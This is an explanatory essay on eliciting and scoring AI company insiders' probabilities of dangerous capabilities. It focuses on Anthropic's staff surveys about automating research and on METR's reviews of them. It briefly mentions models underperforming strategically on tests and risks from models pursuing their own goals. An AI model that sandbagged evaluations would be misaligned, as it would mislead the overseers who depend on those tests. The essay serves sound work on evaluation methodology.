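# Eliciting and Combining AI Insiders' Probabilities of Near-Term Dangerous Capabilities

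## What insiders are asked and what a good probability is

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know a subject well when a decision cannot wait for measurement. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reserves the term for formal, documented procedures, so asking a colleague for a best guess does not count. Nuclear safety analysts pioneered the method, and volcanologists and public-health researchers have since adopted it. Companies that build the most advanced AI models now need something like it because they have to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. These are abilities, such as automating AI research or giving substantial help with a biological weapon, that could contribute to severe harm.

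Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a public account of the model's abilities and risks, describes one such question. Before releasing the model in February 2026, Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the probability was over 50% that it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through long tasks).

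The answer went to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy. Together they decide how much protection a model needs. If they had concluded that Opus 4.6 could do the job, the policy would have required Anthropic to write a case identifying the risks of a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how the company had contained them. Regulators also have a stake, because company safety policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, as GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Investors have been reading these judgements too since October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares.

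### What insiders can see

Here, an insider is an employee or contractor of an AI developer who has access to unreleased models or internal results. Independent evaluators who examine a model under an access agreement are not insiders, though they give a fair idea of how much insiders can see.

Part of the advantage is early access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the public release on 9 November, and Anthropic's own staff had the model before METR did. This early period matters for safety because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

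Insiders also see how training is going. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what METR's team examined: performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and roughly fifteen interviews. Very little of this reached the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the ground that it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't trace how METR reached them.

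Some failures don't show up in benchmark scores, and people notice them only by using a model all day. Anthropic's staff found that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising a plan in response to new information and lost track of what it was doing in large codebases. It also failed at real research tasks that a junior colleague would have found straightforward.

Outside assessments can rely heavily on insiders. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, its main evidence, apart from what it already knew about trends and earlier models, came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests itself. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the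 company's own.

(Being inside is still not the same as knowing. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after the fact, an admission that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced through successive versions of the prospectus.)

### Capability now, capability later, and harm

Insiders can be asked whether a dangerous capability exists now, whether it will exist by a given date, or whether harm will follow. One person can sensibly give very different probabilities for the three questions, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

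Whether a model has a capability now is a matter of fact, but tests can miss a capability if no one has yet found the right tools to bring it out. When asked to speed up a piece of machine-learning code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Even people who have tested a model therefore hedge their conclusions. METR was "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

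The probability that a capability will arrive by a given date is a forecast, which can differ from a judgement about a current model. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic published a system card saying that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The next day it told investors that the company had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner observes that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. The probability that a capability exists today and the probability that it will exist by a later date still constrain each other. Unless the capability can disappear, an expert who gives a 20% probability that it exists today cannot consistently give 15% that it will exist by March.

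The entry-level-researcher question holds the model fixed but allows for three months of improvement in the tooling around it. A respondent who is thinking about next quarter's model is therefore answering a different question.

A dangerous capability can be likely while catastrophe remains unlikely, because harm needs further steps. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Suppose an insider gives a 40% chance that a model can substantially help someone make a known weapon, and a 1% chance that, if it can, somebody will cause a catastrophe with it this year. The probability of catastrophe by that route is then 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.4%.

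The insider has an advantage in estimating the 40%. The 1% depends on who wants to attack, what else they need and whether the safeguards hold, and a machine-learning engineer has no special knowledge of most of that. Possibly nobody does, since Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. They consider elicitation ideal for quantities that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Whether a model could do a junior researcher's job fits that description fairly well, because one could find out by giving it the job for several months, but the release decision has to be made before then.

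### Thresholds, and tests that have stopped working

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers write thresholds down early to settle what counts as dangerous before they have a finished model ready to ship.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with protective measures. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons, and its measures include filters on dangerous requests and precautions against theft of the model. A higher threshold covers systems that could do the work of the few specialists able to develop novel weapons. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.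 It has become harder to tell whether a model has crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic instead treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubled means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. The word "expect" makes the threshold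 a forecast, but the definition includes no minimum probability. An executive who counts a 55% chance of doubling as enough could therefore declare the threshold met months before one who waits for 95%.

Developers first tried to settle such matters with tests. A model that fails at small pieces of a researcher's job cannot do the whole job, so a low score rules the capability out. A high score proves much less, because the test tasks are short and self-contained and the job is not. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated research tests. On one suite it scored 0.6124, where anything under 0.6 would have ruled the capability out. It still fell short on some tasks, such as the harder cases in a compiler-writing test, but Anthropic no longer considered the tests useful for ruling the capability out and based its decision mainly on the staff survey.

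Outside testers have had the same problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Setting one by testing alone would have required more hard tasks than METR had ready. Assessments therefore rely on judgement informed by a lot of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls them "a function of vibes" but grants that most of the resulting decisions are good.

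### Calibration and overconfidence

If a decision has to rest on judgement, that judgement should at least be expressed as a number. The lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey was "unlikely", defined as under 50%. Respondents who believed 1% and 45% would therefore have ticked the same box, a defect METR raised in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The difference between those probabilities matters a great deal to a decision about catastrophic risk.

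Good probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If an engineer gives 10% to each of forty separate events and about four happen, the engineer is well calibrated at that level. If twelve happen, the engineer was overconfident. Overconfidence means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for what one knows.

Nobody can check calibration from a single answer, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Small probabilities are especially slow to check. If an expert says 1% for each of twenty independent events that actually have a 5% chance, the probability that none of them occurs is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and in that case the expert will appear to have been right.

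For quantities, such as the number of months until a model passes some test, experts give a credible interval, which is a range they believe contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 90%. An insider might give a range of 3 to 20 months. If an expert's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about one in ten should miss the true value. Colson and Cooke calculate that such an expert would still miss three or more times out of ten with probability 0.07, four or more times with probability 0.01, and five or more times with probability 0.002. Three misses could therefore be bad luck, but five almost certainly mean that the intervals were too narrow.

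Credentials are not enough to show that an expert's probabilities are accurate. Across 33 studies that tested experts against known answers, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than one-third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

An expert can also be calibrated but uninformative. An interval of 3% to 90% for the share of a population exposed to some hazard very likely contains the true value, but it is almost useless to a decision-maker.

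### Two ways to score a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared error: with p for the stated probability, and an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the score is (p − outcome)². Lower is better. An expert who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. (Some authors add up the error on both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

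The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what occurred. The same 30% forecast scores −ln 0.3, or 1.20, if the event happens, and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if it does not.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is 30% but says 10%, perhaps to sound reassuring. Based on that belief, their expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Saying 30% gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. In general, someone who believes q and says p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on what the person says, and it is zero when p equals q.

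Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. Drop the squaring, score people on the plain distance between p and the outcome, and the best strategy for someone who believes 30% is to say zero:

| Stated probability (true belief 30%) | Expected plain distance | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
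| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The choice between the two proper rules matters most for rare events, which many questions about dangerous capabilities concern. Suppose the right probability is 1% and an expert says 0.1%. This error makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse, but the expected logarithmic score about 25% worse. The drawback of the logarithmic score's sensitivity is the "infinite" penalty in the table. If an expert gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens, no later forecasts can repair their average score.

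A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their score, and an insider who owns shares in the company has other incentives. A forecast can also only be scored once the outcome is known. We may never know whether Opus 4.6 could have replaced a junior researcher by May 2026, so analysts have to score experts on other questions.

### What "defensible" means

A probability is defensible if a critic can check how it was produced. It can still turn out badly, since events given a well-calibrated 5% probability happen about one time in twenty. Colson and Cooke hold that expert judgements count as scientific data only if they meet standards of accountability, neutrality, fairness and empirical control (someone can test them against observations). For insiders' probabilities, these standards amount to five conditions.

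1. The event is clear. Written resolution criteria decide whether it has happened, and two strangers applying them would agree. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked Anthropic for something close to this: institutional and individual views on relatively precisely defined quantities, ideally with a third party running the staff surveys.
2. The procedure is on record, including who chose the experts, the exact wording they saw, whether they conferred, and any answer that changed afterwards.
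3. The analysts have tested the experts on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know or soon will.
4. There is a stated rule for pooling the answers into one number, and the analysts fixed it before they saw the answers.
5. The experts have disclosed their interests. Anthropic holds that its outside evaluators should own no equity in the company. Many insiders could not meet that standard, so readers of their estimates need to know what they own and who pays them.

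## How AI companies have surveyed their own staff

Anthropic first polled its staff about a capability threshold in May 2025, and four people answered. It has since put similar questions to larger groups. By February 2026, its main evidence that a new model could not automate research was a survey of sixteen employees. METR later examined that survey in detail, including the wording the staff saw, so outsiders can follow how Anthropic used the answers to make a safety decision.

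### Three surveys in 2025

For Claude Opus 4, the four members of technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They kept notes and transcripts and estimated how much more productive the model made them. When Anthropic also asked them directly whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, all four said no.

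Anthropic's rule was to treat the survey as ruling out the capability if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. The company would also weigh what participants reported about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It called the survey an initial, qualitative measure and expected to change both the method and the rule. It chose to ask people because a set of test tasks that represented the whole job might cost more and work less well than measuring the effects of AI inside the company.

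"Fewer than half" is a lenient standard. In a group of eighteen, eight experienced researchers could say that a model can do a junior colleague's entire job, and the vote would still count towards ruling that out. The leniency hardly mattered for Opus 4, because the model also scored 0.355 on a suite of research tasks where any score under 0.6 ruled the capability out.

In September 2025, Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with seven researchers who had used early versions of the model in the weeks before its release. None of them thought it could replace a junior researcher. Six estimated their productivity gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, far below a tripling of productivity.

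Four of the seven attributed most of their gain to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than to any improvement in the model since Opus 4.1. The person who reported 100% had begun to work differently, mainly by managing several AI agents at once. The median is a sensible summary of a typical employee's productivity, but the person who gets the most out of the model may be a better guide for ruling out a capability, since colleagues could be working the same way in three months.

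Anthropic relied more on its survey for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The model had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out that it had crossed the capability threshold, so the company surveyed eighteen employees, including some of the heaviest internal users of the model in Claude Code. None believed that it could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering role. Anthropic agreed, because the model would struggle to stay coherent over several weeks of work and lacked a junior researcher's judgement and ability to collaborate. It added that models with highly effective scaffolding might not be very far from the threshold.

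The median respondent reported a twofold productivity boost, but the mean was above threefold. Anthropic's 2025 rule used the median. If it had used the mean, the same eighteen answers would have failed the test.

Anthropic did not expect to depend on such surveys for long. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, in which it would argue that the model was unlikely to cause harm by pursuing its own goals. It would then be doing the work the threshold required whether or not a model had crossed it, so it would not have to make difficult calls about borderline cases. Three months later, however, it still made a difficult call about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

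### Sixteen answers on Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked sixteen employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, allowing three months for modest improvements to scaffolding and tools, so their answers involved a forecast. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it. Anthropic directly messaged the five who answered differently to clarify what they meant. According to the company, they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or "had more pessimistic views upon reflection" about the model. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

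One of the five never directly answered the threshold question, even after the follow-up, so that account was not quite accurate. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show what the person would have said about the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

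By the standard that Anthropic had set in 2025, even the original answers would have passed, since five out of sixteen is fewer than half. So the follow-up did not rescue a failed vote. What it changed was the impression left on readers of the risk report, who learned that no participant thought the model met the threshold. (The system card did mention the five, so a diligent reader could have found them.)

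The five also suggest that the question was easy to misread. If several people had the wrong threshold in mind when they gave a worrying answer, some of the eleven who ticked "unlikely" may have too, perhaps one that was harder to meet. Anthropic messaged only the people whose answers implied higher risk, so any mistakes in the reassuring direction stayed in the data.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 respondents think the capability is more likely than not, and 15% of people on each side tick the wrong box. Twelve unworried people then look worried and three worried people look unworried, so 29 people appear worried in total. If the analyst messages only those 29 to check their answers, the twelve false alarms are removed and 17 remain. Messaging all 100 would have given the true number, 20.

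The sixteen also gave widely different estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all sixteen gave a figure and only one said 700%, the mean of the rest would be about 115%.

### METR's review

METR (2026) began reviewing the risk report's section on automated research on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a private supplement that included the survey questions and details of the follow-up. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of this pilot, but it let METR publish the review on 8 May without redactions.

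METR's original version treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version dropped that objection and a smaller one because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The smaller objection was that the risk report had left out "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

The other objections stayed in both versions. METR graded each one as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, while a critical one would have made METR disagree with that conclusion.

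METR considered the coarse answer options a significant issue, since no number of ticks beside "<50%" can establish that a capability is very unlikely.

METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, a concern it rated as equally serious. Its randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's survey answers about their own work. It was even more sceptical of answers about how far better tools could push a model that the respondents had barely used. Judging whether a better scaffold would fix a model's failure by May takes a different kind of knowledge from observing the failure today, and two hours with the model may not provide it.

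METR was somewhat less troubled by the survey's wording, and rated the framing as a minor issue. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", using its label for the next tier of risk and safeguards, ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4). The introduction called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". METR did not think it improper to mention this purpose, but found it plausible that the title and introduction would nudge employees towards answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The table containing the crucial question was more obviously slanted. Its label referred to capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents read the expected answer before giving their own.

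METR gave the selective follow-up the same grade. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The small sample of sixteen answers was also a minor issue. Anthropic could probably have gotten more, since 132 of its engineers and researchers answered a separate survey about how AI was changing their work.

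Two further significant objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The first was that Anthropic's conclusion covered automated research in every field, but its evidence concerned only AI research, which it used as an early proxy for the rest. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with data comparing fields. The second was that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, which a staff survey about full replacement would miss. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become several times faster without any junior researcher's job being fully automated.

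### Why METR agreed anyway

Despite these objections, METR relied on other evidence to accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR had tested the model itself, and by the time of the review the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results, an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

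METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

But most of the reassuring evidence arrived after the release. When Anthropic had to decide in February, nobody had months of public use to look back on, and the same will be true for the next model.

METR recommended that Anthropic let staff choose an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or write down a percentage. It also recommended that the company survey more people, describe what access they had to the model and for how long, and use neutral wording. In addition to the survey, METR recommended tracking measures that change before staff opinion does, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing power produces) and spending on the inputs to AI research.

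### What 0 of 16 shows

Suppose for the moment that the sixteen were a random sample of comparable staff and that all of them really did answer "unlikely". How many of their colleagues might still disagree? If a share p of the staff disagree, the probability that sixteen random people include no dissenter is (1 − p)^16. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

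p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Up to about 17% of comparable staff could therefore disagree. The same method gives a bound for each of the surveys, and for the different ways of counting the Opus 4.6 answers:

| Survey | Respondents | Answers against ruling out | Largest share of comparable staff who could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
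| Opus 4.6, as Anthropic counted it | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, with the non-answer as a dissent | 16 | 1 | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 16 | 5 | 55% |

One person's missing answer raises the bound from 17% to 26%. The survey's first answers don't rule out that most comparable staff would have declined to call the capability unlikely.

The respondents were probably not a random sample. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose heavy users, who know the model's failings well but may also like it most. Colleagues also talk to one another and see the same demonstrations, so sixteen answers may provide much less information than sixteen independent ones would.

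More importantly, the 17% is an upper bound on the share of staff who dissent, not the probability that the model has the capability. If every employee at Anthropic put that probability at 40%, they would all tick "<50%", and the survey would record 0 of 16 dissenting. Surveying a thousand people would lower the bound to 0.3%, but the staff's estimate would still be 40%.

To get from the survey to a probability, one has to know how the staff would have answered if the model did have the capability. Say an analyst starts at 20%. Say also that if the model can't do the job, there is a 90% chance that all sixteen end up at "unlikely", and that if it can, there is still a 30% chance, because people overlook what better tools might achieve. A unanimous result then lowers the analyst's probability to

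(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If the staff are less perceptive, so that the chance of unanimity is 70% even when the model can do the job, the probability falls only to about 16%. These inputs are invented, and real ones would have to come from the staff's record on questions whose answers are now known.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

The productivity figures kept rising after Opus 4.6. Staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported being roughly four times as productive as without AI. But a fourfold gain for individuals doesn't make a company's research four times faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half four times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast.

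Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has been concerned with that overall pace, and a vote on whether one model could replace one junior researcher no longer settles whether the company has crossed its threshold. Recent system cards have accordingly included estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

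An estimate close to a threshold raises the same reporting problem as the staff survey did. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't show how close that guess was to two.

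### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's investigation that autumn was much larger than any of the staff surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

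The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on choices in the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

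Treating the main interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a rough probability that the pace had at least doubled. That probability is about 37% if the curve is centred on METR's estimate of 1.9, and 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval, about 2.05. Neither figure accounts for the disagreement between methods, so the chance that the pace had doubled was close to even.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly explain a large part of the doubling. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. For a rise from 1 to 1.9, this would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

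Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump, at Mythos, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought they should have been less surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time, correctly in this case, that progress was accelerating.

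The assessment had better data but still relied on judgement. Its conclusion was the view of most of the METR staff who worked on it, which implies that some did not share it. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers who can't see the evidence would benefit from knowing how individual METR researchers' estimates varied, for the same reason that readers of the February risk report would have benefited from sixteen percentages.

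### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic also told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

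Declaring a threshold met before the evidence is conclusive is cautious, and it avoids the problem with Anthropic's February survey, whose overly coarse scale counted everything below 50% as a no. But such a declaration is harder to check. Outsiders with access to the data can dispute an observed doubling, whereas a forecast of one can be wrong only if it includes a date, and is informative only if it includes a probability. The wording of Anthropic's later forecast doesn't indicate how likely the doubling is.

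### Other developers

Anthropic's surveys may not be typical of the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers may ask their own staff similar questions, with or without publishing the answers. Publishing a flawed survey exposes a company to criticism that it could avoid by publishing nothing.

Outside assessment could make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with several developers, recommends periodic, industry-wide third-party assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, an improvement on Anthropic's power to veto METR's review of its February risk report. But METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

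## Writing a question that can be answered and checked

Some of the sixteen people whom Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 had the wrong threshold in mind when they answered. A more precise question might have fixed that, but surveying more people wouldn't have. The European Food Safety Authority tells its assessors to agree on a question that someone could answer precisely if they had enough information. "Could this model replace a junior researcher?" fails that test, because even someone who knew everything about the model would have to ask which researcher, doing what, and with how much help.

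### What the question has to specify

The question should name a model or define a class of models. "Today's best models" could mean only the latest public releases, or also include an unreleased model that finished training last week. An insider who has used that model may give a much higher probability than a colleague who hasn't heard of it. They will appear to disagree about AI when they are thinking of different models.

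The question should also describe the task and how well the model has to do it. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, it will succeed at least once in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Someone who says the model "can do" the task could mean either figure. One success may be enough for a person building a weapon, if they can tell which attempt worked, but an employer would expect a researcher to succeed more reliably.

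With enough work, question writers can often turn a vague idea into thresholds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote a question about AI systems taking away people's rights by administrative means. It resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or do any of several similar things.

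A numerical threshold doesn't help if it can be met in an uninteresting way. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for AI forecasters, calls this a trivial pathway. Suppose someone had asked insiders when AI would automate research, and had counted research as automated once AI wrote 90% of a company's code. Anthropic has already passed that mark, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, yet people at the leading companies still set the overall research direction and make the major decisions.

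The time window needs exact dates. The wording should also make clear whether the model only needs to have the capability by the end date or someone must also have demonstrated it by then, since a demonstration may come months later.

Someone then has to decide whether the event happened, and the question's wording may not settle it. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling meals made from cultured animal products. As the deadline approached in 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or even as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between putting the details into rules beforehand and stating general principles with a procedure for deciding the details later. AI changes quickly enough that rules written in December may not fit the models available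 in June, so it makes sense to write detailed rules, add a sentence on the question's purpose, and name a judge for anything the rules don't cover.

The judge needs access to internal productivity figures and records of code changes, which are among the most informative data on AI's role in AI research according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A company has an interest in how its own staff's forecasts are judged, so an outside evaluator with access to internal data is a better judge.

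A question about a dangerous capability can also go wrong because nobody runs the test. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a similar problem with a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as no. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone tests the model and a 40% chance that it passes if they do. If "untested" counts as "no", the correct forecast is 20%, and the company can lower it by testing less. It is better to cancel the question if nobody runs the test and to ask separately how likely the test is. Better still, the company can commit to running it.

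All these details make the question long, and busy people read only the title. Metaculus' *Question writing*, a guide from a forecasting platform, recommends moving the details into fine print but says the title must still match the conditions for resolving the question. It also helps to pretest questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the researchers who run a series of large AI surveys have test respondents think aloud about what each question means. Pretesting might have helped Anthropic with its safety policy. Readers found the policy's wording about AI doubling the rate of progress unclear, and Anthropic had to publish a clearer definition in April 2026.

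### Capabilities that testing has missed

The tools and effort allowed need particular care, because a capability can exist for months before anyone tries hard enough to find it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models unusually large budgets of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On twelve problems from FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score, though the gain varied a lot between models. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this experiment did not measure the most they could do.

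There is no standard way to correct a score for a small budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, a bigger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they were not. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the largest budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do.

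AI researchers call the shortfall the elicitation gap. (Elicitation here means drawing performance out of a model, not expert elicitation.) A developer's test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues, because an outsider with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the same model. Models can also underperform strategically on tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers got the result is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

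The amount of effort a question allows should depend on who might use the model. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), extrapolates from the effort spent in testing to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers rated this fairly well but wanted to know what resources the developer had in mind, so a question for insiders should give a figure for those resources.

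If forecasters are asked whether a model has a capability, nobody can conclusively confirm a "no", because someone may later find a method that reveals the capability. Asking about the result of a specified test avoids this problem. For example, "Will the model score at least 60% on this test, with these tools and 50 million tokens per task, when this evaluator runs it in March?" will have an answer by April. Some studies of AI risk have similarly tied experts' estimates to individual benchmark tasks.

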